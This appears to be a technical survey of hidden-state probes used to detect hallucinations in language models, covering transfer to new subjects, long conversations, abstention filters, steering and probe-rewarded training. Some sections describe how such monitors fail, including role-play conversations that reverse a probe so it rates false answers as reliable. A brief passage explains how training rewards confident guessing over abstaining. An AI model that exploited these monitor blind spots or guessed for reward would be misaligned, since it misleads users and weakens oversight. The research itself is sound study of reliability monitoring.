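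The prompts used only four sentence templates, which may have made the unassociated errors unusually easy to detect, because a probe could learn what a hidden state looks like when the template dominates it. Chatbot users phrase their questions in many ways, which would make this pattern less regular.

Hidden states may still contain information about truth beyond recall. On Llama's associated errors, the last-token probe scored 0.69, while the answer's probability and the person's popularity did no better than guessing. A score of 0.69 is too weak for most uses, but this was the hidden states' largest advantage over those two scores. The probe's score may be low because associated errors are harder to detect with a linear probe and 2,000 training examples.

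### When the context is wrong

A model can also make a confident error because it was misled by false statements in its prompt, which can come from retrieved documents or its own earlier replies. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) tested how such statements affect the signs of uncertainty in a model's output.

The researchers took 3,000 questions with supporting passages from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the passages to include plausible false information. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each question 15 times with no passage, 15 with the correct passage and 15 with the false one. They then looked at the questions that a model mostly answered correctly without a passage but mostly got wrong with the false one.

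Their measure of uncertainty uses the $K$ largest logits, $a_1$ to $a_K$, for each token:

$$\text{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} (a_k + 1)}$$

Larger logits count as more evidence, which lowers the uncertainty. In the paper's example, Qwen2.5-7B has to name the US president. Without context, its first token indicates Joe Biden, and the five logits shown give an uncertainty of 0.045. When the prompt claims that someone called Oliver Trump won the 2024 election, the model gives that name instead, and the uncertainty falls to 0.033.

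Across the test questions, uncertainty stayed low or fell in all three models when a passage contradicted what the model had learned. The effect was strongest in Gemma 3 12B and weaker in Fanar 9B, an Arabic-focused model. The researchers report a shift in the uncertainty distributions but don't say how many wrong answers a detector would miss when a passage misleads the model.

Low measured uncertainty doesn't always mean that the model gave its answer a high probability, because adding 10 to every logit lowers the measured uncertainty but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The measure and the probabilities agree in the Oliver Trump example, where the top token's probability among the five tokens shown rose from about 98% to almost 100%.

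Groundedness scores wouldn't solve this problem, because a reply that repeats a false passage is grounded. Detecting the error requires evidence from outside the passage.

Zhou and colleagues also trained probes on hidden states, but they introduced them for questions without added context, so their results don't show that a probe would catch an answer caused by a false passage. On trivia, math and TruthfulQA, the best of four probe types beat the best of three output-side scores in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.009 to 0.152 in AUROC. On TriviaQA, the advantage was never more than 0.04. In the remaining case, Gemma on TruthfulQA, an uncertainty score computed from the logits reached 0.790, while the best probe reached 0.733. These figures compare probes with single scores, so they are little evidence of how much a probe would add to several output-side scores combined.

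### Flagging guesses

A signal that mainly reflects recall is still useful if most errors are guesses. In Cheang and colleagues' data, unassociated hallucinations made up 84% of Llama's errors and 86% of Mistral's. A developer could use a probe to flag replies where the model seems to have little relevant knowledge, without claiming that every other reply is true. "The model may be guessing" would be a more accurate warning than "this reply is false", since some guesses are right.

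But the text and output probabilities can also flag many of these guesses. For Llama's unassociated errors, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.86 for the answer's probability and 0.87 for the person's popularity. Much of the signal could come from whether the name is obscure, which a developer can look up without running a model. Cheang and colleagues didn't combine these scores, so we don't know how much the probe adds to the other two.

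The mix of hallucinations also depends on what people ask about. For the least popular people in the dataset, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated hallucinations and only 1% were associated ones. For the most popular, 34% were unassociated and 14% were associated, so associated hallucinations made up 29% of the total. A chatbot whose users mostly ask about well-known people may therefore produce more associated hallucinations, which a probe is likely to miss.

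## Does a score still work on new subjects and in long conversations?

A model makes different errors on different subjects, so a probe fitted on one subject can do worse on another even if the model hasn't changed. In earlier work, CH-Wang and colleagues found that probes transferred poorly between grounded tasks, and Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on trivia lost accuracy on long replies. In a conversation, the text the model processes also grows with every turn, so a probe fitted on single questions is soon scoring hidden states unlike those in its training data.

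### Where the signal is strongest

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten datasets covering trivia, math, film reviews, common-sense reasoning and questions about a supplied text. The models could answer at any length, but each test was a single question.

In a reply such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", whether the answer is right depends on the word "Hartford". The researchers call such words the exact answer tokens, and used another language model to find them when simple text matching failed. The table compares the AUROC of probes at two positions with that of a score that needs no hidden states, the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens. WinoBias tests whether a model links a pronoun to the right person when a gender stereotype suggests the wrong one.

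| Model | Dataset | Probe, last token of the reply | Probe, exact answer | Lowest logit, exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | WinoBias | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Math | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | WinoBias | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
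| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Math | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The exact answer was the better position in every row, although the gain was small for Llama on trivia. The probe's advantage over output-based scores also varied. In the base versions of both models, the lowest probability among the exact answer tokens did as well as the probe on TriviaQA (0.85 against the probe's 0.84 for Mistral, and 0.82 for both with Llama).

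Later papers also read activations at this position, including *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), which analyzes where such signals come from. The position suits factual questions better than conversation in general, because a reply that offers advice or sympathy may contain no exact answer.

### Right answers that the model rarely gives

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether a probe could identify a correct answer that the model usually fails to give. They sampled 30 answers to each question and selected the one the probe rated most likely to be correct. In one TriviaQA example, the question was which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. Mistral answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the correct answer, once.

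On questions where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer but gave the right one at least once, the probe's choices were much more accurate than the model's usual answers, by 30 to 40 points in some categories of error. The researchers conclude that a model can encode the right answer and still consistently give a wrong one.

Part of the gain follows from the category's definition. A majority vote can't be right when at least half of the answers are the same wrong one, so any method that sometimes picks a rarer answer has room to improve. But accuracy also rose on TriviaQA, WinoBias and Math as a whole, which is harder to explain by the definition. The result shows that the hidden states for right and wrong answers to one question often differ in a way that a probe can use, but not that the model had already selected Blaenavon before writing Caerleon.

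### Moving a probe to another dataset

Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of the ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. Most results were above 0.5, which looks like evidence that one signal for correctness works everywhere.

However, they used an unusual measure:

$$\text{transfer score} = \max(\text{AUROC},\ 1 - \text{AUROC})$$

The transfer score counts a reversed signal as a signal, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.3 gets a score of 0.7 even though it ranks right answers as riskier than wrong ones more often than not. This makes sense for testing whether two datasets share a direction, but a developer with no labels for the new subject wouldn't know to reverse the ranking. The score also can't fall below 0.5, so a result slightly above 0.5 means very little. The researchers chose each probe's layer and token position using the dataset they were about to test it on, which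 favors transfer a little more.

Even with these advantages, the probes rarely did better on a new dataset than the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens, which needs no training. Most of the apparent transfer could therefore come from information the output layer already provides. Most exceptions were between datasets that require similar skills. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and questions about film roles, which all require recalling facts, and among three datasets that require common sense. A probe trained on trivia also worked on math, but one trained on math didn't work on trivia, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

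### A trivia probe used before the answer

A probe can also estimate, before the model writes anything, whether it will answer a question correctly. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested this with six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state at the end of each question, then averaged the hidden states separately for the questions that the model went on to answer rightly and wrongly. The difference between the two averages gives the direction for the probe:

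$$w = \mu_\text{right} - \mu_\text{wrong}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{(h - \mu) \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then $w$ is (2, 0) and $\mu$ is (2, 1). A new question with the hidden state (2.5, 4) gets a score of 0.5, so it lies slightly on the "right" side. The second number has no effect because its average is the same in both groups.

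The researchers fitted this direction on TriviaQA and applied it to five other datasets. Three have factual questions: the country a city is in, the year a notable person was born, and the country that won an Olympic event. The fourth has simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", and the fifth, GSM8K, has multi-step word problems. The table shows the AUROC.

| Model | TriviaQA | People | Cities | Medals | Simple sums | GSM8K |
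|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.680 | 0.840 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |

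The trivia probe worked on questions about people and cities and on simple sums, less well on questions about medals, and hardly at all on the word problems in GSM8K. Unlike the sums, word problems take several steps, and a hidden state recorded before the first step can't reflect a mistake made in a later one. Arithmetic alone can't explain the poor result, because the probe did well on the sums. The models solved only 10.7% to 44.3% of the word problems, so the result may not apply to a stronger chatbot that works through each problem in writing.

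The probe transferred better to the three factual datasets than a classifier trained on the text of the TriviaQA questions. The text classifier had the higher AUROC on TriviaQA itself for five of the six models, but the probe's was higher in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and new factual dataset. This result favors hidden states over question wording, but it doesn't answer the objection raised by Orgad and colleagues, because a score computed before the answer can't be compared with the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

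A transferred probe can rank questions well and still fail with a fixed threshold. On the city questions, the trivia probe for Ministral 8B had an AUROC of 0.840. But when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used the threshold from TriviaQA to predict whether each answer was right, the accuracy was 0.500. They appear to have given right and wrong answers equal weight, which would make this no better than guessing. A probe and threshold fitted on city questions reached an accuracy of 0.774. A developer would need a few labeled replies from the new subject to reset the threshold, and the same may be true of the probes that CH-Wang and colleagues moved between tasks.

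### One direction or several

If a model had a single direction for correctness, probes trained on different subjects should find roughly the same $w$. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that most pairs of directions from the smaller datasets were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity near 0. The main exception was the pair from cities and people, which were also closer to the TriviaQA direction. Noise from too few examples probably doesn't explain the low similarities, because the TriviaQA probe needed only about 2,560 questions to match its full performance, and each of the other datasets had at least 6,000.

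On GSM8K math problems, a probe trained on trivia predicted the model's success with an accuracy of 0.500 to 0.503, while a probe trained on GSM8K reached 0.654 to 0.671. The hidden states therefore contained some information about whether the model would succeed, but the trivia probe did not detect it.

An invented example shows how a probe can fail on a new subject. Suppose that right and wrong trivia answers have average hidden states of (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and right and wrong math answers have averages of (0, 2) and (0, −2). A probe trained on trivia uses only the first number, so it gives right and wrong math answers the same score. A probe trained on equal amounts of both has a direction proportional to (1, 1) and separates right from wrong answers in both subjects. Poor transfer is therefore evidence that the model doesn't use a single direction for every kind of correctness, but one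 probe could still cover several subjects if its training data included all of them. That probe may do slightly worse on each subject than one trained on that subject alone, and it may still fail on subjects missing from its training data.

### When a conversation reverses the score

Besides changing the subject, a chatbot's users argue, invent scenarios and ask the model to play a part, and the hidden state for a later answer can reflect all of this. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects a probe for factual answers, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B.

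They gave the model yes-or-no questions with both possible answers, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" followed by "Yes" or by "No", and recorded the hidden state at the answer token. A logistic regression learned to separate factual from non-factual answers. The researchers summarized its performance with a margin, which adds up the differences between the two answers' scores:

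$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \bigl[\phi(q_i, \text{factual answer}) - \phi(q_i, \text{other answer})\bigr]$$

The score $\phi$ is the probe's total before it is converted to a probability. If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2, the question about sound adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, the question adds −3, and the probe favors the false answer, "Yes".

The researchers began with a game in which a user announces that it's "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The script then shows two reversed answers. After this, the direction fitted on ordinary questions also reversed, so the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. The probe may have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one. To separate the two, the researchers added opposite-day questions to the training data and labeled them by the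 real facts. The resulting direction stayed the same whether or not the game was on.

They then replayed two conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. One was a published conversation about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The table shows how often Gemma answered questions correctly before and after each conversation.

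| Questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The probe's margin for general facts stayed roughly the same. But for questions about the topic of the conversation, the margin became negative in both cases, so the probe scored non-factual answers higher than factual ones when the model had begun to give non-factual answers. A reliability score based on this probe would have rated many of those errors as reliable. A developer who checked the probe during the conversation with a few science questions would have missed the problem.

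The reversal appeared at the first layer where the probe could separate factual from non-factual answers, about a third of the way through the model, and persisted through the later layers. It was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. In Qwen3 14B, the researchers reproduced only the opposite-day result, because that model answered the consciousness questions at close to chance even without a conversation.

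They also ran several controls to find out what caused the change:

- Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation instead of receiving a script. The direction still reversed.
- Two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. The margin switched back and forth depending on whose turn it was.
- The model received a science-fiction story about people living inside the sun, or about a language model that becomes conscious. The first changed the margin very little and the second somewhat more, but both had a much weaker effect than the conversations.
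- After the chakras conversation, the user asked the model to review its replies, and it criticized them. The margin moved a good part of the way back but didn't become positive again.

These controls suggest that reading about strange claims isn't enough to reverse the direction. The effect was strong when the text presented the claims as the model's own side of the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the effect as role-play. The argument between two copies of the model supports this interpretation, because a lasting change in the model's stored knowledge of the world would be unlikely to reverse with every turn.

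The evidence comes from a handful of unusual conversations, each of which needed its own set of questions. Some people would also dispute which answers about consciousness are factual, which is one reason the researchers included chakras. No one yet knows how often an ordinary conversation about travel or software reverses a probe.

### Why a probe fitted on single questions can fail later

A probe's weights are fixed after training, but the hidden state for the same answer depends on all the text before it. Suppose the first number in a hidden state indicates whether an answer fits the model's role, and the second indicates whether it is true. When a chatbot answers a single question, its role is a helpful assistant, so true answers fit the role. True answers have the hidden state (1, 1) and false ones have (−1, −1).

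Probes with weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5) all separate these answers perfectly, so no test on single questions can show which one training produced. If the model then plays a spiritual guide and gives a false answer with the state (1, −1), the first probe scores it 1, the second −1 and the third 0, so only the second still works.

The direction that Lampinen and colleagues trained with opposite-day questions still reversed in the longer conversations. Such questions should help training find the second probe, because the true answers in that game don't fit the role. Real hidden states must therefore be more complicated than the two-number example, and covering one kind of role-play in the training data didn't protect the probe against another.

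Contrast-consistent search, which trains without labels, didn't help either. It looks for a direction that gives opposite scores to the "yes" and "no" versions of a question. After the conversations, the directions it found often did worse than chance, sometimes even on general facts.

### What hidden states keep from earlier turns

Many users change their minds during a conversation. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studies dialogues in which a user looks for something such as a hotel or restaurant, and the model has to turn the conversation into a database query. The study uses eight chat-trained models and two public dialogue collections, MultiWOZ and SGD. These are real multi-turn dialogues, although the tasks are narrow.

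For example, a user might ask for a cheap hotel in the north and later switch to the south. To write the query, the model needs the type of service (a hotel), the details the user has restricted (price and area), and the current values of those details (south for the area). The researchers trained linear probes for each of these at the last position before the model writes its query. The probes recovered the type of service well, with an F1 of 0.926 to 0.976, and the restricted details less well, with an F1 of 0.752 to 0.808.

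The values themselves were much harder to identify from the last position before the query. In 3,255 test cases where the user had stated a value three turns earlier, a probe on the hidden states at that mention identified the value 96% to 99% of the time, but a probe at the last position before the query did so only 18% to 31% of the time. When the researchers inserted the name of the relevant detail, as in "hotel; area:", accuracy at the next position rose to between 62% and 94%. The model seems to retrieve the value when needed instead of keeping a complete summary at the end of the conversation.

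This is a problem for a score computed from one late hidden state. It may be easy to read from that state that the user cares about a particular area, but hard to read which area they named.

Probes also have difficulty when users change their minds. In 304 cases where the user replaced one value with another, probes could still read the old value at its original mention with 87% to 90% accuracy, and the new one at its own mention with 89% to 94%. The old value necessarily stays readable there, because later tokens can't change an earlier token's hidden state. But a probe at the last position identified which value was current with only 48% to 58% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

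On a matched set of test dialogues, Mistral 24B and two models with about 70 billion parameters chose the current value in 76% to 82% of the cases that the probe got wrong. The information was therefore available to these models in some form that a probe at this one position didn't capture. Nonlinear probes were no better in the four models where the researchers tried them.

A value can also keep influencing the query after the user replaces it. Dokme and Heck blocked the model's access to the mention of a value and measured how much its preference for that value fell. The drop averaged 14.66 units of log-probability when the value was still current and 6.31 units after the user replaced it. Just after a change, all eight models depended more on the new mention. Four turns later, four models depended more on the old mention, and the other four showed no clear difference.

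To see how often a model fails to use what its hidden states contain, the researchers sorted the details that it left out of its queries. Qwen 7B omitted 687 in total:

| Type of omission | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The probe found no sign that the detail mattered | 230 | 33% |
| The detail mattered, but the model preferred a wrong value | 38 | 6% |
| The detail mattered and the model didn't prefer a wrong value, but the query left it out | 197 | 29% |
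| Unclear | 222 | 32% |

In at least 29% of the omissions, the necessary information appeared to be present but the model didn't use it. The true share is uncertain because many cases were unclear. Across five models tested on MultiWOZ, only 31.8% of the queries were exactly right. Finding the right information in the hidden states is therefore weak evidence that the reply uses it, so a reliability detector has to compare that information with what the model wrote.

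### Using changes in the score as the signal

If a score can drift or reverse during a conversation, its movements might be informative in themselves. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, start from the observation that models often contradict themselves when a user keeps questioning them, and they expect this to happen more often when the first answer was wrong. Their method, SpikeScore, has three steps:

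1. The model answers a question, and a series of prepared follow-up prompts extends the exchange to 20 answers.
2. SAPLMA, the small neural network for judging statements, estimates the risk that each answer is wrong.
3. SpikeScore finds the sharpest bend in the resulting series of scores.

The bend at turn $k$ is the second difference, which compares a score with those just before and after it:

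$$\text{SpikeScore} = \max_{k}\ \bigl|s_{k+1} - 2s_k + s_{k-1}\bigr|$$

The SpikeScore is the largest absolute bend among the turns that have a neighbor on each side. In an invented series of scores, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.35, the bend is 0.9 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.4 at the second turn, 0.3 − 1.8 + 0.4 = −1.1 at the third, and 0.35 − 0.6 + 0.9 = 0.65 at the fourth, so the SpikeScore is 1.1. A steadier series of 0.2, 0.25, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.25 has bends of −0.1, 0.15 and −0.15, so its SpikeScore is 0.15.

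The formula should help on new subjects because a constant shift in the scores cancels out. Adding 0.1 to every score in the second series, for example, leaves the SpikeScore at 0.15. A probe that gives all math answers a higher risk than trivia answers therefore causes less trouble than it would with a fixed threshold. Even a probe that works backward on a new subject, giving $1 - s$ instead of $s$, produces the same SpikeScore, because only the signs of the bends change.

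Deng and colleagues trained SAPLMA on one of six datasets at a time and tested it on a mixture of the other five, which included trivia, reading comprehension and math. With Llama 3.1 8B, conversations that began with a wrong answer had more than twice the average SpikeScore of those that began with a right one, whatever the training dataset. The scores also varied more after wrong answers, so the two groups may still overlap considerably. The researchers report that SpikeScore beat other detectors on new subjects in tests with four models.

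Like the EigenScore, SpikeScore can miss errors that the model repeats consistently. If the probe scores every answer 0.1, the SpikeScore is 0, even if every answer is wrong. It is also 0 if the probe flags every answer with a score of 0.9. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it needs 19 more answers to judge one.

SpikeScore also relies on prepared follow-up prompts, while a real user might steer the conversation into role-play. If the probe reversed halfway through, as in the chakras conversation, it could produce a spike even if the first answer was right. SpikeScore is therefore better suited to checking an answer in a separate, simulated exchange than to monitoring the real conversation.

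### Following the hidden state from turn to turn

The hidden states themselves also trace a path through a conversation, and a developer can measure that path without fitting a probe for correctness. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, recorded the hidden state at the end of each user message, always at the same layer, and calculated two properties of the path. The first, temporal curvature, is the cosine similarity between one step and the next:

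$$\kappa_t = \cos(h_t - h_{t-1},\ h_{t-1} - h_{t-2})$$

If the path goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1), the steps are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the curvature is 0.71. If the last point is (0, 1) instead, the second step is (−1, 1) and the curvature is −0.71, because the path has partly turned back. Despite the name, a higher value means a straighter path.

The second property, the variance slope, measures how quickly the points spread out as the conversation continues. In both examples, the variance of the first two points is 0.5. The third point raises it to 1.33 on the straighter path but only to 0.67 on the path that turns back, so the slopes are 0.83 and 0.17.

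The researchers used math and coding problems that a simulated user revealed piece by piece, and airline and shop customer-service tasks in which the model could look up and change records. In all six combinations of task and model, successful conversations had a higher average curvature than failed ones. The differences were mostly small, ranging from 0.030 to 0.148 on a scale from −1 to 1. Successful conversations also had a higher variance slope in all six, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in either airline comparison.

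Length complicates these comparisons. Failed conversations were longer because the model retried steps and got stuck, and a longer path tends to bend and spread more whether or not the model succeeds. To reduce this effect, Liang and colleagues took one hidden state per turn and aligned the conversations by turn number. Comparing the same turn across conversations should remove most of the effect of length, but averaging over a whole conversation might not, because longer conversations contribute more late turns.

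The two measurements may help detect that a task is going wrong before it ends. But like a probe on the prompt's last token, they can't be used to distinguish a right reply from a wrong one to the same message.

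## Do replies improve when a system acts on the score?

A reliability score helps users only if something changes because of it. A chatbot can decline to answer when the score is low, or a developer can adjust the model's hidden states or train the model on the score. Improving replies in these ways is harder than predicting which replies are reliable, because a signal that a probe detects easily may have no effect on the reply, and acting on an imperfect score removes good answers along with bad ones.

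### A signal that doesn't reach the reply

Researchers reported in a 2026 forum post, not a reviewed paper, that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often fails to decline unanswerable questions even though a probe can identify them from its activations. They tested it on SelfAware, which has 2,338 answerable questions and 1,031 unanswerable ones, such as predictions and matters of opinion. A linear probe on the activations at the prompt's last token, about halfway through the model, separated the two kinds with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, but the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

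The probe's balanced accuracy of 97.4% averages its success on answerable and unanswerable questions, while the model's 24.4% refusal rate covers only the unanswerable ones. The model declined answerable questions slightly more often (641, or 27.4%). A fairer comparison with the probe treats every refusal as a judgment that the question has no answer, which gives the model's behavior a balanced accuracy of 48.5%, about the same as guessing.

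Even so, the gap may not be as bad as it looks. A model can reasonably decline an answerable question when it doesn't know the answer, and a sensible discussion of a matter of opinion counts here as a failure to abstain. A small language model labeled the replies, and the researchers checked only 15 of its labels. Only the answerable questions came from existing trivia datasets, so the probe may have picked up a difference in style. A probe for unanswerable questions also might not detect wrong answers to ordinary ones.

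Surprisingly, a stronger signal didn't make the model more likely to abstain. On average, the unanswerable questions it answered lay slightly further toward the "unanswerable" side of the direction than those it declined. We would expect the opposite if the model used this direction to decide when to abstain.

One possible cause is that training rewards guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) summarizes an argument for this by Kalai and colleagues (2025). If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always beats declining. If a wrong answer loses a point instead, the same guess averages −0.8 points, and declining is better.

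### Declining to answer

A developer can make a chatbot abstain without changing the model, by substituting a refusal for any reply that scores below a threshold. Choosing the threshold is difficult. Conformal prediction methods set it using labeled validation examples and a target for how often the accepted predictions should be right.

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, used a version of this with linear probes on the last token of the prompt. They chose the lowest threshold $q$ that satisfied

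$$\frac{\text{cases with } p_\text{max} \ge q \text{ that the probe got right}}{\text{all cases with } p_\text{max} \ge q} \ge 0.9$$

Here $p_\text{max}$ is the highest probability the probe gives to any option. Suppose there are 200 validation cases and the target accuracy is 90%. At a threshold of 0.80, the probe accepts 80 cases and gets 70 right (87.5%), which is too low. At 0.85, it accepts 60 and gets 54 right (90%). If no lower threshold reaches the target, the developer uses 0.85, and the probe makes no decision in the other 140 cases (70%).

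Conformal methods have a mathematical guarantee only if the validation cases and the new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change their statistics. This condition fails when a chatbot's users move to new subjects or its conversations grow longer than those in the validation data. The usual proof also assumes a somewhat different rule for setting the threshold, so it's safer to treat the 90% as a target. When Ashok and May tested predictions of whether a model would follow a required data format, accuracy fell to 84% on one dataset.

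The probes in this study predicted how the model would behave, such as whether it would decline a question, not whether its answer would be correct. They made confident predictions for 15% of the questions in one dataset of answerable and unanswerable questions, 44% in SelfAware and 83% in a set of harmful and harmless requests. Over 90% of these predictions matched the model's behavior. When the probes made no confident prediction, the system withheld nothing and the model answered as usual.

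A chatbot that used the same rule with a correctness score would have to withhold every reply below the threshold. It would also need a better probe. When Ashok and May tried to predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, their probes did little better than guessing, although Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had some success with trivia from the same position. If the score doesn't separate right replies from wrong ones, the threshold will either accept almost nothing or miss its target.

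In *Ensembling Multiple Hallucination Detectors Trained on VLLM Internal Representations*, Nakamizo, Miyazato and colleagues (2025) describe a filter that withholds answers. They entered it in a Meta competition where systems answered factual questions about photographs, some taken with smart glasses. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost a point, and "I don't know" earned nothing.

The team used an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts images. They trained logistic regressions on activations averaged over each answer's tokens and kept the 65 that worked best, 7 from hidden states and 58 from attention heads. The system averaged their estimates of the chance that the answer was right, and replaced the answer with "I don't know" unless the average exceeded 65%. The table shows the results for this system and for a simpler filter based on the answer's log-probability.

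| Test | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions, no filter | 20.7% | 73.5% | 5.8% | −0.528 |
| Single questions, log-probability filter | 6.4% | 8.4% | 85.3% | −0.020 |
| Single questions, internal filter | 8.2% | 4.5% | 87.3% | 0.036 |
| Conversations, no filter | 26.8% | 37.9% | 35.2% | −0.111 |
| Conversations, internal filter | 15.5% | 6.1% | 78.4% | 0.094 |

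On single questions, the filter removed 94% of the wrong answers but also 60% of the right ones. Of the answers that remained, 65% were right, compared with 22% before. The log-probability filter withheld almost as many answers and did worse. But the filter scored only 0.036 points per question more than a system that always said "I don't know", which would score 0.

The gain in multi-turn conversations was larger, at 0.094. The filter also worked on the competition's private test data, scoring 0.104 on conversations and about the same as before on single questions. These are some of the few results from real multi-turn exchanges, although every question concerned an image. The model was wrong so often that suppressing most of its answers made sense, as hedging did for BlenderBot.

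A system withholds fewer right answers when its score is more accurate. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project at Stanford, used number puzzles in which a model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.98. A small Qwen model solved 55% of the puzzles on its first attempt, and when the system answered only the half with the highest probe scores, 98% of its answers were right. In 100 puzzles, it would withhold about 44 wrong answers and 6 right ones.

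But a computer can check answers to these puzzles exactly, so nobody needs a probe to decide which ones to withhold. Developers would need a probe for long factual replies, where probes have been much less accurate.

### Moving the activations

A system that abstains withholds some of the model's answers but doesn't change them. Steering changes the model's activations while it writes, to try to improve the answer.

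Kenneth Li and four colleagues introduced a well-known version, inference-time intervention, in 2023. They trained a probe on each attention head to separate true answers from false ones and selected the heads whose probes did best. As the model wrote each token, they shifted the outputs of these heads toward the side associated with true answers:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $x$ is the head's output, $\theta$ is a direction of length 1 that points from false toward true, and $\sigma$ is how much the outputs normally vary along that direction. The developer chooses the strength $\alpha$. A small $\alpha$ may have no effect, and a large one can make the text evasive or garbled.

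Steering also tests whether a direction affects the reply, which a probe's accuracy can't show. Suppose the first number in a hidden state determines the answer, and the second usually rises and falls with it but has no effect of its own. A probe that uses the second number may predict errors well, but adding to that number raises the probe's score without changing the answer.

Yeung and Ramaswamy found no clear benefit from pushing their puzzle model's hidden state along the probe's direction. In 97 attempts, they stopped the model at the end of its reasoning, applied the push, and let the model write its answer. They repeated this with random directions as a control. At the three strengths they tried, accuracy with the probe's direction was 7 points lower, 2 points higher and 3 points lower than with a random one. With 97 attempts, differences of this size are well within chance, so a large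 benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

If moving a model's activations toward "true" doesn't improve its replies, the model may still use information about correctness, because it could use a different direction from the one the probe found. Even when the method works, it can't supply facts that the model's weights don't contain, such as the birthplace of some obscure person.

### Training a model to correct itself

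The most ambitious use of the score is to train the model on it. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this with Google's Gemma 3 12B in *Features as Rewards*. They all work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the result.

The researchers had Gemma write long, fact-filled replies to about 20,000 prompts on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another language model, picked out about 5 million factual claims and checked them with web search. The 23% for which it found no support count as hallucinations here. The researchers used Gemini's labels to train four probes on Gemma's hidden states. The first finds the tokens that make up a claim, and the second estimates whether the claim is a hallucination. The third and fourth estimate whether a correction or a retraction has resolved the problem.

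Training used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and each update makes the better-rewarded ones more likely:

1. Gemma writes a reply, and the first two probes flag claims with an estimated risk of at least 70%.
2. For each flagged claim, Gemma writes 32 responses. Each one keeps the claim, retracts it or corrects it.
3. The matching probe scores each correction or retraction, and that score becomes the reward. Keeping the claim earns nothing.
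4. An update to Gemma's weights favors the responses with higher rewards than the others for the same claim.

Retractions could earn at most 0.65 and corrections up to 0.95, because retracting a claim is much easier than fixing it. The original version of Gemma also checked that each response was readable and specific, and vague ones earned no credit. The researchers estimated that the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with the probes, compared with $344,000 if Gemini had fact-checked every attempt using web search.

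After training, the same probes monitor each new reply. When they flag a claim, the model writes 32 possible responses. The system finds the most common type among them and inserts the best-scoring response of that type into the text, and the model continues from there. A typical correction begins with something like "actually, let me check that".

The main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations on 999 test prompts, each a single request. The table shows the drop in hallucinated claims per reply, averaged over three training runs.

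| Stage | Hallucinated claims per reply |
|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 |
| Trained model without the probes | 15.8 |
| Trained model with corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 |
| After allowing for claims it fixed, retracted or damaged | 7.4 |

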